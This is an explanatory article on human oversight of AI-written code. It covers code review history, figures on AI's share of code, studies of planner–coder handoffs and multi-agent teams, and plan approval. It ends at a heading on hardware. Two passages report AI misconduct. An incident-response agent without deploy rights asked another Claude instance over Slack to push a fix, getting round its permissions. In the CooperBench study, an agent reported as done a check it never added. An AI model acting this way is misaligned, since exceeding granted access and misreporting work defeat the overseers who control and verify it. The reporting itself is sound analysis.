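# Human oversight of AI-generated code and designs when AI systems build on each other's work

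## How a software change is checked, and what AI authorship changes

Human oversight of AI-generated code means that people check software written by AI systems and take responsibility for using it. It grew out of code review, in which one programmer examines another's work before it goes into a product. Early AI tools suggested a few lines at a time, and a programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion. A coding agent reads a codebase (all the files from which a company builds its software), edits files, runs commands and proposes changes with little step-by-step direction. At some companies, coding agents now write most of the code. Other AI systems often plan and review that code, so the person who approves the result is judging work that several AI systems contributed to.

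### One change from request to release

Suppose a shop sells office supplies online, and its business customers want their tax number printed on their invoices. The request reaches the engineers as a short note, usually called an issue or a ticket. Someone then designs the change by deciding which part of the system holds the number, which program fetches it, and what the invoice shows when a customer has none. For a change this small, the design may be one paragraph or exist only in the programmer's head. A large feature gets its own design document, and colleagues may comment on it before anyone writes code.

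The programmer writes the code in a separate copy of the codebase and then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that the team checks before accepting. The pull request shows a "diff", a line-by-line comparison of the old and new files. Automated checks, which engineers call continuous integration, run on every pull request. They cover style rules, scans for known security weaknesses, and tests that run the code and compare its output with the expected output. If a check fails, the programmer normally goes back and fixes the change.

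Code review comes next. Someone other than the author, or nowadays another system, examines the proposed change. Many companies appoint code owners, people or teams who must approve changes to a given part of the codebase. The reviewer comments on particular lines, the author revises or argues back, and eventually the reviewer approves. The team can then merge the change into the shared codebase and release it to customers. Engineers watch the running system afterwards and can withdraw the change if invoices start to fail.

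Suppose the invoice change has a flaw in its design. The design takes the tax number from the customer's account, but a few large accounts cover several companies, each with its own number. The code follows the design exactly, and the tests pass because they only use accounts with one company. A reviewer who reads the diff sees two dozen tidy lines that do what the ticket asked for. Only someone who knows how the shop's accounts work, or who asks why the number should come from the account, is likely to notice that some customers will get invoices with another company's tax number.

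### What code review was for

Code review was originally meant to find defects. In 1976 Michael Fagan formalised the code inspection, in which the author and reviewers met in one room to go through the code. Inspections found faults but were slow and cumbersome, and most organisations later moved to a lighter form in which a reviewer reads the diff on screen when convenient. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues studied this lighter form at Google in *Modern Code Review* (2018), using logs of about 9 million reviewed changes, 12 interviews and a survey of 44 engineers.

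The early employee who introduced code review at Google told researchers studying the practice there that its main purpose was to make developers write code that other developers could understand. Catching bugs was welcome but secondary. Review also meant that more than one person knew each piece of code, so the knowledge was more likely to stay when somebody left. Zhang's *Notes on Paper "Modern Code Review"* (2019), a reader's summary of the study, lists the purposes in order: readability, education, maintaining norms, gatekeeping and accident prevention. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, by Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), draws a similar list from earlier research and includes team awareness and governance.

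Through gatekeeping and governance, reviewers take on some responsibility for a change. A developer at Google typically needed approval from at least one reviewer before a change could go in, and the review tool logged who gave it. If the invoices go wrong, there is a record of who, besides the author, judged the change fit to ship.

Sadowski and colleagues found that the median change at Google altered 24 lines, had one reviewer and completed code review in under four hours. More than 80% of changes needed at most one round of revisions, and most drew no comment beyond the approval. All 44 engineers in the survey called code review valuable, yet only two said that the comments on their latest change had found a bug. That is a small sample of volunteers at one company, and many of the changes were so small that they left little room for bugs. Still, the result fits what the employee said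 about the purpose of review, and it fits poorly with the idea that review catches most errors. Earlier studies that the paper cites also found that reviewers make fewer useful comments as changes get larger.

Reviewers also differ in review depth, which is how much attention they give a change, from skimming it to reconstructing how it works. The log records an approval the same way regardless of depth.

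A check this light depended on conditions outside the review itself. The author had written the lines and could explain them. Google's tool recommended reviewers who had recently edited or reviewed the same files, so the reviewer often knew the surrounding code. The changes were small, and the median reviewer handled only four a week. AI authorship weakens the first of these conditions, because there may be no person who worked out the code line by line. The volume of AI-written code also puts pressure on the others.

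### The same path with AI in each role

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a detailed account of such a process by its deputy security chief, Jason Clinton. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* describes much the same stages as the invoice change, with Claude at work in every one. At the planning stage, an application built on Claude reads the project's design, compares it with a public catalogue of attack techniques and suggests protections. Claude then writes most of the code, following instruction files that contain the company's security rules, and checks its work for common vulnerabilities as it goes. When a pull request opens, several review agents examine it alongside conventional scanners, each agent checking for one narrow type of problem. After release, an alert triggers another agent, which reads the logs, looks for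 the cause, writes the incident report and in some cases drafts the repair.

Engineers set the aims and, in Clinton's description, are responsible for the final approval. But how closely a person reviews the code depends on its risk tier, which is based on how much harm a fault could do.

Within such a process AI systems build on each other's work in three ways, and an error travels differently in each.

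When models work in sequence, one model, the planner, writes the design, and another, the coder, turns it into code. They may be two copies of the same model with different instructions. If the planner wrongly writes that the tax number comes from the customer's account, the coder receives an instruction that looks complete and has no particular reason to doubt it. Following the plan more closely makes the coder reproduce the mistake more exactly.

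A model acting as *checker* reviews what another model has made. A reviewing model that receives the plan and the diff for the invoice change will find that they match. It could catch the fault if it also looked at how accounts work, and Clinton's review agents draw on records of past incidents for this sort of context. The worry is that two checkers may have correlated errors, meaning they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. The second checker then adds less than its own accuracy suggests. Two models that share training data, or are given the same incomplete plan, may overlook the same thing.

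*Over time.* Months later, someone asks an agent for an annual tax report. The agent finds a working method for looking up tax numbers in the invoice code and reuses it. The original error is now in two places, and the second looks like confirmation of the first. Corrections can accumulate the same way. At Anthropic, when an agent discovers a new class of bug, the instruction files are updated so that later code avoids it. But if nobody follows what successive agents have built, the codebase accumulates comprehension debt, the gap between what it does and what the people responsible for it understand.

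These chains sometimes form without anyone designing them. Clinton recounts that Anthropic's incident-response agent had no permission to deploy repairs. After a model upgrade, it contacted another Claude instance over Slack on its own initiative and asked that instance, which could write code, to push the fix. A human review gate stopped the change. The agent had stayed within its own permissions but tried to get around their limits by using another agent's. Clinton has since advised counting an agent's access to other agents as part of its own access.

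### How much code AI writes

Clinton puts Claude's share at about 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and says that the company's engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Both numbers come from Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, which explains how the company arrived at them. The 80% is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. People did not type all of the other fifth, because the attribution system has gaps and ordinary programs generated some of those lines automatically. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates included scripts and experimental code. More recently, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), a report on the company's October stock-market filing, gave 90% in its headline for Claude's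 own code, which may not be the same body of code that the August figure covers.

The eightfold increase is measured in lines of code. The essay compares 2026 with slightly different baselines, 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another, although output per engineer had already begun to rise during 2025. Anthropic itself calls the number "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

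Kwa, a researcher at METR, which measures AI capabilities, has tried to work out by how much (Kwa, 2026). AI may use more lines for the same job. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they were allowed AI. Dividing eight by a middle value of 1.83 leaves about 4.4, though Kwa calls that middle value sketchy, and the models in the trial are long out of date. Some of the new code is also barely useful, and nobody would have bothered to write it by hand. Code is also only part of the work. If researchers used to spend half their time on it, then under a standard economic model, eight times the code yields about 2.8 times the research output (the square root of eight). Kwa's final estimate is roughly 2.5.

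These discounts do little to help reviewers. Anyone who means to read the code still has to read the padding, and a barely useful tool can still contain a security hole. The eightfold figure is too high as a measure of productivity, but it may be about right for the amount of text that now arrives for checking.

Counts from elsewhere are lower, and they measure different things. Google's *Cloud Next '26* (2026) reported in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it, but gave no detail on how carefully they did so. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026), published in January, cited a study in *Science* which found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions by US programmers on the code-hosting platform GitHub. The article also included two different estimates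 for Anthropic. Boris Cherny, who heads the company's coding product, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code there, while a spokesperson gave 70% to 90%.

Surveys use a looser category that includes AI-assisted code. In one by the code-analysis company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" an average of 42% of their code in 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites that result alongside Google's and concludes that the industry-wide share remains unmeasured.

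The growth of AI authorship is clearer than its current level. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026) reports GitHub's own count of 110 million such pull requests that month, about six times as many as in March. Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40% over the same period. Together, these figures imply that the total number of pull requests more than doubled in half a year. However, people may have heavily rewritten some of the agents' drafts.

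Epoch AI, a research group, measured output in engineering time rather than lines or drafts. It had language models estimate how long each merged pull request in OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of core contributors' active days produced work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved.

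These figures don't show which code a person looked at. A line counts as AI-written whether an engineer specified it in detail and studied the result or nobody read it. Studies disagree about how often people now review agents' pull requests.

Finding enough time to review AI-written code is nonetheless hard. Nolan quotes Cherny saying he shipped 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. The median developer in the Google study sent out about three changes a week. Developers there spent a median of 2.6 hours a week reviewing, or roughly 40 minutes for each of four changes. Dividing medians gives only a rough estimate, and changes vary in size, but at that rate 27 pull requests would take about 18 hours to review. The strain also appears across the industry. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI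 tools. They found that coding agents raised coding productivity, but reviews then took longer and more changes needed revision, so only part of the gain reached the firms' output.

A company in this position can hire more reviewers, accept shallower review, or let people stop reading some of the code and instead examine the design, the tests, the reviewing agents' reports, or a sample of finished changes. Any of these might or might not have caught the wrong tax numbers. Somebody at the shop still has to be able to tell a customer that the invoices are right. What must that person have examined before saying so?

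## One model designs and another implements

Someone who has to vouch for the invoices could start by tracing how the request became code. When one model plans and another writes the code, the plan may be wrong, as it was about where to find the tax number. The code may also depart from a sound plan, which is harder to notice because the plan and the code can each look reasonable when read alone.

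### From the request to tested code

The planner receives the request and writes a plan as a text file. It can usually read the codebase but not change it. A developer who describes such a workflow at david.coffee wants the plan to cover the files to change, the steps, the data involved, the assumptions, and how to validate and undo the result, but not to include full code. Other models criticise the draft over several rounds, the developer adds comments, and a cheaper model then carries out the finished plan.

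Developers disagree about how many decisions the plan should make. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026), a study of agent teams, instructs its planner to write a "decision-complete" plan, which leaves no judgment calls to the model that implements it. By contrast, an Anthropic engineer built a system for creating whole applications in which the planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification but leaves the detailed technical choices open, because a wrong detail would carry through into everything built on it. But when the plan leaves choices open, the implementing model makes decisions that may never be written down.

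The Anthropic system originally dealt with this by requiring an agreement before any code was written. At the start of each stage, the coder and a separate evaluating model agreed in writing on what would count as finished. For one stage, the level editor of a game-making program, they set 27 criteria. The evaluator then opened the running application, clicked through it as a user would, and sent the failures back to the coder.

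Systems also differ in what the coder sees. *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave the coder both the original task and the plan. *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* (Shafin, Rafi and colleagues, 2025) imitated a traditional chain of departments. One agent turns the request into a requirements document, an architect agent turns that document into a design, and a developer agent receives only the design. If the design omits a condition from the request, the developer agent cannot look it up.

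The planner's doubts may not reach the coder either. Wang and colleagues instructed their planners to leave out deliberation, uncertainty and discarded approaches. This keeps the plan short, but it makes the planner's guesses look the same as its well-supported steps.

Once the code is written, a tester runs it. In Shafin and colleagues' system, the tester is another agent, which writes its tests from the original request. When a test fails, the developer agent receives a report and revises the code, for up to three rounds. Test reports usually go back to the coder rather than the planner, so repeated failures produce new code for the same plan.

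### Why teams split the work, and when one model does as well

The most common reason to split the work this way is cost. Coding takes a lot of model output, and a cheaper model may be able to do it if a better one has planned the program. Wang and colleagues tested this on 175 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, which checks each program against a set of tests. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both planned and coded, it solved 66.9% of the problems. When Sol only planned and Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, wrote the code, the pair solved 71.1%. A model with only 4 billion parameters solved 24.6% on its own and 50.1% with Sol's plans. On a second benchmark, Sol did slightly better when it handled both steps than the pair did (41.2% against 38.4%). The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the scores probably understate what these models can do.

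Splitting the work also keeps each model's task small. The Decoder describes a large agent system at the coding-tool company Cursor in which planners write no code and workers do no planning. A lone agent on a long job has to track both the overall goal and the current step, and it tends to drift. Speed is another reason to split the work. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Cursor's own account of its experiments, reports that single agents work well on focused tasks but are slow on complex projects, so the company ran hundreds of them on one project at the same time.

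Models can also have different strengths. Wang and colleagues describe a counting problem that two small models, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B, both failed when they wrote code directly. Qwen found the right method but could not turn it into working code. Ministral wrote working code when given Qwen's plan, while the other three pairings of planner and coder failed. This is a single case selected by the researchers, but it shows that a model can be useful for planning even if it codes poorly.

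A separate plan may add little when a strong model works on a self-contained task. Sol solved 65.7% of the LiveCodeBench problems with no plan and 66.9% with its own plan, a difference of about two problems. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did worse after planning for itself, falling from 65.1% to 56.6%. A weaker planner can also lower a strong coder's score. With plans from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Sol's score dropped to 60.0%.

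The evidence from longer tasks is similar. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on repairing real software and completing tasks in a terminal, with and without a written plan that the model kept up to date. In this study, the same model planned and coded. Planning made the weaker models more successful. It hardly improved the stronger models' accuracy but made them cheaper to run, mainly because they did less repeated checking after an edit.

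The Anthropic engineer's results fit this pattern, though they rest on a few builds that the engineer judged personally. With Claude Opus 4.5, the full team cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent to build a game-making program. The team's version worked, but the game in the single agent's version did not respond to the controls. After Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer stopped dividing the work into stages and moved the evaluator's check to the end of the run. The engineer kept the planner because without it the coder started building immediately and produced a less ambitious program.

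### What gets lost between plan and code

The most detailed study of this handoff is *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap*, by Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025). They reasoned that a reliable team of agents should still solve a task when its wording changes but its meaning doesn't. They tested three agent systems, Self-Collaboration, MetaGPT and PairCoder, each running on GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o or DeepSeek-Coder-V2. The planner and coder in a system were always the same model in different roles. The tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP (short exercises), CodeContest (competition problems) and CoderEval (functions from real GitHub projects).

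The researchers began with tasks that a team had already solved and had GPT-4o reword them in one of four ways. It could rephrase a sentence in other words, insert an extra sentence that followed from the description, expand one sentence into two, or condense two into one. The team then attempted the new version ten times. If all ten attempts failed, the researchers recorded a failure. If any succeeded, they scored the rewording to decide whether to build further rewordings on it:

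score = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − ĉᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (1 − cos(pᵢ, p̂ᵢ))

Here n is the number of attempts, ten in this study. The value cᵢ is 1 if attempt *i* at the original task passed its tests and 0 if it failed, and ĉᵢ is the same for the reworded task. The vectors pᵢ and p̂ᵢ are numerical representations of the two plans, and their cosine is close to 1 when the plans have similar meanings. If nine of ten attempts passed before the rewording and six passed after it, and the plans had an average similarity of 0.85, the code part is 0.3, the plan part is 0.15, and the score is 0.45. The search kept any rewording with a score above zero, so it moved towards versions that made the code fail more often, changed the plan, or did both.

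The teams failed to solve between 7.9% and 83.3% of the problems they had originally solved, depending on the system, model and collection. GPT-4o generally held up best, but its results also varied widely.

| System, running on GPT-4o | HumanEval | MBPP | CodeContest | CoderEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Collaboration | 16.9% | 16.6% | 37.5% | 38.7% |
| MetaGPT | 17.9% | 12.8% | 39.2% | 27.6% |
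| PairCoder | 10.1% | 7.9% | 16.1% | 66.7% |

PairCoder compares several plans and picks one, which may explain its good results on the first three collections. On CoderEval, it lacked the example tests it normally uses to correct its code. The 83.3% figure is for MetaGPT with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on competition problems, and that team had initially solved only about 15% of them.

These percentages come from a deliberate search for wordings that caused trouble, with a limit of 10,000 queries, so they don't measure how often an ordinary change of wording will break a company's system. In a manual check of 500 rewordings, 99.2% kept the original meaning.

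To find the cause, two developers read a sample of 150 failures, including the plans that had passed between the agents. In 113 of them (75.3%), the developers judged the plan logically correct but found that the coder had failed to implement it properly. The plan was wrong in 23 cases, and the task was ambiguous in the other 14.

Lyu and colleagues sorted the 113 handoff failures into five patterns. The largest group, 32.7%, involved a core concept. In one task, removing duplicates meant deleting every element that occurred more than once. The plan repeated the phrase without explaining it, and the coder kept one copy of each element. In 22.1% of the failures, the coder left out a condition, such as the special treatment of zero in a calculation. Another 19.5% involved edge cases, unusual inputs that the plan mentioned without giving the correct result. Complex logic, such as an instruction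 to sort the coordinates of each row by columns, accounted for 15.9%. The remaining 9.7% came from phrases about quantities or positions, such as "at least as much as".

Bad handoffs are harder to distinguish from bad plans than the 75.3% suggests. A plan that repeats "remove duplicates" without defining it contains no false statement, but it is a poor plan, and a stricter judge might have blamed the planner. Lyu and colleagues also compared teams only with other teams, and a single model might have failed on some of the same rewordings. Still, the sample shows that a reader who checks a plan for logical errors will miss many of the faults that later appear in the code.

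The repair has two parts. First, the system generates two rewordings of the request and divides its ten attempts among the three versions. Second, a monitoring agent works between the planner and the coder. It reads the request and the plan, explains the key terms and the phrases about quantities, breaks up complicated steps and works through three edge cases. After the coder finishes, the monitor compares the code with the expanded plan and can send the code back once.

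With this repair, the teams solved between 40.0% and 88.9% (eight of nine) of the problems that the search had broken. When the researchers ran the whole search again on the repaired teams, it found up to 85.7% fewer failures. The repair added about three seconds to attempts that had taken 11 to 16 seconds. However, a problem counted as solved if any of ten attempts passed, so a team that ships its first attempt would see less benefit. In one system, which the researchers analyzed by cause, the repair fixed 83.9% of the handoff failures and also 57.1% of the faulty plans, although they had not designed it for those. Since the monitor reads the original request, part of its value may come just from having the request read a second time.

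### What changes with stronger models

The models in that study are now several generations old. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the rewording test, but their results with newer models make it unlikely that coders routinely misread other models' plans. In 27 of 44 pairings of different models, the coder did at least as well with the other model's plan as with its own. In nine of ten comparisons, the same planner was best for every coder in the group, which would be hard to explain if each coder misunderstood plans in its own way. However, the coders were also given the original task, so they could recover what a plan had left out. The tasks were also short puzzles, and real software has far more unstated conditions.

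On real software, current agents still omit much of what they need to know from their plans. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares what three coding agents worked out before coding with a checked list of what they needed to know. Averaged over six models, Claude Code covered 79.7% of the points about where to edit, 64.5% of those about how to make the change, and 41.6% of those about constraints and how to validate the result. The corresponding figures were 65.6%, 49.0% and 37.1% for OpenAI's Codex, and 43.8%, 31.1% and 24.8% for OpenCode. Not all of these omissions become bugs, because an agent can respect a constraint in its code without having mentioned it beforehand, but coverage was lowest for constraints and validation, the part of the plan that a tester would rely on.

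### How a missing case passes its tests

Suppose the ticket for the invoice change has two requirements. Every invoice should include the business customer's tax number. If the shop has no number on file, it should hold the invoice and ask the customer for one. The planner condenses the second requirement in its plan, and the coder and the tester both work from that plan.

| Document | Customers with no tax number |
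|---|---|
| Ticket | Hold the invoice and ask for the number |
| Plan | "Handle missing tax numbers gracefully" |
| Code | Omit the line and send the invoice |
| Test | Create an invoice for such a customer and check that no error occurs |

The coder has to choose an outcome and picks a common one. The tester reads "gracefully" the same way, because in most software it means that the program should not crash, so the test passes. A reviewer who compares the code with the plan will find that they match, even though some customers are receiving invoices they cannot use to reclaim tax.

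More tests of the same kind would not help, because they would all repeat the planner's omission. A tester working from the ticket, as in Shafin and colleagues' system, would test for a held invoice, and the test would fail. A coder with access to the ticket might at least notice the conflict.

One remedy is to force the planner to consider such edge cases before it chooses an algorithm, as the system described in *SolidCoder* (2026) does. The paper treats overlooking edge cases in planning and faulty checking afterwards as separate problems, because solving one doesn't solve the other. In the invoice example, this step would probably lead the planner to consider customers with no number, but it wouldn't tell the planner what the shop wants done about them, which only the ticket records.

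Each additional document is another chance to lose that sentence. Suppose it passes from the customer's email to the ticket, then to the plan, the task list, and finally the code. If a requirement has a 95% chance of surviving each of these four handoffs, independently of the others, its chance of surviving all four is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. For a change with ten requirements, the chance that all ten survive is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

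The 95% figure is an illustration, and real handoffs are unlikely to be independent. If every stage tends to drop the same awkward requirements, most of the loss happens at the first handoff, and as many as 95% of requirements could still reach the last stage. The calculation also assumes that lost requirements are never restored, but any agent that can read the original request may restore what an earlier one dropped.

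### Longer chains and whole repositories

Shafin and colleagues measured how a full chain of roles affects the code produced. They used 100 tasks that each required a Python class, a group of related functions that share data. Compared with asking the model for the code directly, the chain cut the share of correct solutions by 37.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 39.8% for DeepSeek-Chat, and raised it by 9.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The code was cleaner and had fewer missing pieces, but more of it did the wrong thing. All three models are small or old by today's standards. Still, this pattern could mislead reviewers, who may take tidy code as a sign of care.

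*An Evaluation of Role-Based Multi-Agent Code Generation on Repository-Scale Problems* (Donato, Hagar-Dent and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on rebuilding 12 Java projects from GitHub, either alone or as a team of agents. GPT-5 first wrote a requirements document for each project from its documentation, then built the software again. The team's planner divided each project into roughly 30 to 54 tasks and assigned them to agents with different roles. After each task, the agent summarized its work for the next agent. On average, these summaries named between 84% and 91% of the files the agent had changed, depending on the size of the project. This is one of the few direct measurements of what information agents pass on in a handoff, although naming a file is much easier than conveying a requirement.

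One version of the team stopped when it finished its tasks. In the other, an agent compared the code with the requirements and sent the planner a list of what was missing, up to ten times.

| | One model | Team | Team with comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes that compiled at once | 31% | 22% | 40% |
| Intended behaviours that the code appeared to address | 61% | 55% | 78% |

The plain team did worse than the single model on both measures, and the team that went back to the requirements did better. We would expect this if handoffs lose information and rereading the requirements restores some of it. But none of these systems produced working software. For the most complex projects, the generated code was 1% to 3% as long as the original code, and the agents only partly implemented error handling and edge cases. The comparison step used only text and never ran a compiler. A coding agent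 that can run its own code would have caught many of the errors that kept classes from compiling. The second row is weaker evidence because a language model judged whether the code appeared to address a behaviour, not whether it worked.

### Several coders at once

When a planner divides a job among coders who work in parallel, their pieces have to fit together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested this with 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Two agents each had to add a different feature to the same code. The features were compatible but usually required edits in the same places. Each agent worked in its own copy, saw only its own assignment and could send messages to the other. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pairs succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features. In a trial with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6%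 with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The researchers read 50 failed runs and found three causes. In 42%, the cause was *expectation*: one agent had explained what it was doing, and the other carried on as if that work would not exist. In 32%, it was *commitment*. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported it as done, but the check was missing after the merge, and its partner had no way to verify the report. In the other 26%, it was *communication*. For instance, an agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer, and both went ahead on different assumptions.

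Messages reduced the number of conflicting edits. They did not significantly raise the success rate, because agents mostly used them to agree on who would edit which lines. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but still failed because they had never discussed what values their code should use.

A fuller specification helps, up to a point. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had two Claude agents write parts of the same class from descriptions with progressively less detail. Their success rate fell from 58% with full descriptions to 25% with only the functions' names and inputs. A single agent's rate fell from 89% to 56%, so the pair did about as well with full descriptions as the single agent did with the least detailed ones.

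Newer models have not removed the problem. In *AECP*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) had agents build whole Python projects from written specifications. On one set of 104 projects, a single Claude Opus 4.8 agent passed 65% of the hidden tests on average, while a team of three that exchanged free-form messages passed 51%. Xue and colleagues then replaced the messages with structured records. Before coding, each agent declared what its part would offer the others, including function names, inputs and return values. An ordinary program rejected finished code that didn't match these declarations. If an agent changed a declaration, the agents that depended on it had to read the new version before they could finish. With these rules, the team passed 68%.

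Across five models and three sets of projects, this team scored 10.6% higher than a single agent and produced 46% more output. In runs with Opus 4.6, the program found that agents still broke at least one of their own agreements in 54% of projects. Using a team did not improve results on easy projects. When the lead agent could choose how many workers to use, it gave 39 of the 104 projects to a single worker, and the whole set finished 19% faster with the same average score.

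A program can enforce this kind of agreement because the agreement covers names, inputs and types. The function that creates the shop's invoices would pass the check, since it takes a customer and returns an invoice as declared. The check would not show whether the function should have held the invoice back, because that depends on the design.

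## Checking a design before it is built

An engineer who knew the shop's accounts could have caught the wrong tax numbers before any code existed by objecting to one sentence of the design. Plans are also quicker to read than code, since a large feature may have a two-page plan but thousands of lines of code.

### What a plan lets an engineer check

| Part of the design | A question about the invoice change |
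|---|---|
| Requirements it assumes | Does every account belong to a single company? |
| Boundaries between parts | Which program looks up the number, and what does it return if there are several? |
| Data and permissions | Does the invoice program need the whole customer record or only the tax number? |
| Failure handling | What happens to the invoice if there is no number? |
| Tests | Which test would fail if an invoice showed another company's number? |

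A plan's assumptions are the hardest part to check, because the plan rarely lists those its author didn't notice, but questions can bring them out. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson for users of the company's coding agent, advises engineers to ask what the change could break, which step is riskiest and which alternatives Claude rejected. It also advises them to keep revising the plan until a colleague who never saw the conversation could build the change from the plan alone.

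The lesson includes a sample plan for a web page where customers follow the status of their claims. The plan lists the files to change, the order of work, one risk and the proof that the page works. The risk is that the claims system accepts only 50 requests a second, so the page has to store recent answers. The proof includes a test of the four states a claim can be in. A reader who knows the business can tell whether there are four. The plan's only note on permissions is to put the new lookup behind the existing login system. A reviewer should ask whether that system stops one customer from reading another's claims.

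Another model can do some of this reading first. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a process in which one agent writes an architecture document that covers components, data structures and error behaviour, then writes an implementation plan. A critic agent compares both with the specification, and the first agent revises them until the critic has no more objections. Some cases go to a human operator, along with the agent's suggested answers.

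### How plan approval works

Claude Code has a plan mode, in which the agent can read files and run commands to explore the codebase but can't edit the source. When the plan is ready, the agent shows it and waits. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the engineer can then approve the plan and let Claude carry it out in "auto mode", approve it but check each edit individually, or send it back with comments. The engineer can also edit the plan directly in a text editor. Plan mode doesn't block source edits in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks.

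In auto mode, a second model screens the agent's actions and blocks those that go beyond the request or look dangerous. An engineer who uses this mode may not see any code until the pull request.

xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a similar feature and recommends it for unclear requirements, ambiguous architecture and major restructuring. It advises users to skip planning for obvious bug fixes, renames and changes with one clear path. The invoice change looks like it has one clear path, so an engineer who followed this advice would probably never have seen a plan for it.

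Default settings also affect how often people see plans. Anthropic's lesson recommends starting sessions in plan mode, but sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team subscriptions start in auto mode unless the user or the organization changes the default. For companies that adopt plan approval, the lesson suggests saving each approved plan with the code and recording who accepted it. Engineers approve routine plans themselves and send riskier ones to a technical lead or an architect.

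### Anthropic's security review of designs

Anthropic's automated security review happens even earlier, when a project is still a design document. A Claude application compares the design with known attack techniques and lists possible vulnerabilities and protections. The security team later connected it to an internal index of company policies, past decisions and related systems, so it could find relevant facts missing from the document. Clinton reports that this saved most of the application security team's time.

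Once the security team trusted Claude's risk assessments, it let project teams approve their own launches if Claude rated the risk low enough. Clinton doesn't give an error rate for these ratings or the share of projects that now skip specialist review. Both matter because when Claude rates a dangerous project too low, the specialist who might have corrected the rating may never see the design. A team that described its project as "add one line to invoices" might well get a low rating. The index would help only if it mentioned accounts that cover several companies.

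### Whether design review still matters when prototypes are cheap

Anthropic argues in a lesson that people should review a design while "changing course is still a matter of editing a document". *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) goes further and argues that reviewers should audit the specification instead of the code, because an error in the specification reaches every program that a model generates from it. One practitioner interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) observed that weak specifications now pass straight into code, since models don't push back on them as an experienced engineer would. The same person estimated that reviewing an AI-assisted implementation by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it.

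Clinton, by contrast, considers detailed architectural review "a less critical gate" now that a team can build several prototypes of a major feature in hours. Anthropic's design review dates from a time when catching a flaw early could save months of redevelopment. Anthropic still runs the review, but it would rather have agents collect context from chats, earlier reviews and the codebase than make teams write detailed documents.

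Rewriting code now takes little effort, as Clinton says, but it only helps if someone notices that the prototype is wrong. A prototype of the invoice change would show a believable tax number, and a tester who tried it on an account with one company would see nothing wrong. Prototypes are better at exposing slow pages, confusing screens and parts that don't fit together, which are hard to spot in a document. New code also won't undo the effects if the shop has already stored data in the wrong form, given a program too much access or sent out thousands of invoices. The design decisions behind those actions are worth checking even when the code takes an hour to write.

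Code can depart from a design even after the design has been reviewed and approved. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study of online banking software, nobody read the code line by line. Confidence came from reviewing the specification, proving a conservation rule and checking that rule while the program ran. The first generated version appeared to work, but when specifications grew past a few pages, the AI sometimes silently dropped whole tasks or sections. A conservation check might not reveal this, because the money in the accounts can still add up if, for example, the program is missing its daily transfer limit.

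Anthropic's lesson addresses this problem with a later review that compares the finished code with the approved plan. If the implementation has to depart from the plan, the plan should change in the same commit (the saved set of edits). This keeps the two consistent, but an agent could also rewrite the plan to fit its code. The code and plan would then match even though the engineer had approved something different, so someone also has to read the changes to the plan. The lesson recommends tracking how often merged code still matches its plan, but gives no results.

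People who test a prototype avoid this gap because they examine what the code actually does. They still need an independent statement of what the program should do, or they can only judge whether its behaviour looks reasonable.

No study seems to have measured whether people who review coding agents' plans end up with better software. The nearest experiment, *Review Beats Planning* (2026), involved only models. On 164 short programming problems, having one model plan before another coded lowered the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about four problems. Having a model review and fix the finished code raised the rate by 9.8 points. Review added only 2.3 points on a second set of problems, which had much briefer descriptions. The paper's explanation is that a reviewer needs a detailed specification to judge code against. If so, even a team that puts most of its effort into reviewing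 code would benefit from a good specification.

### Hardware, where mistakes are expensive

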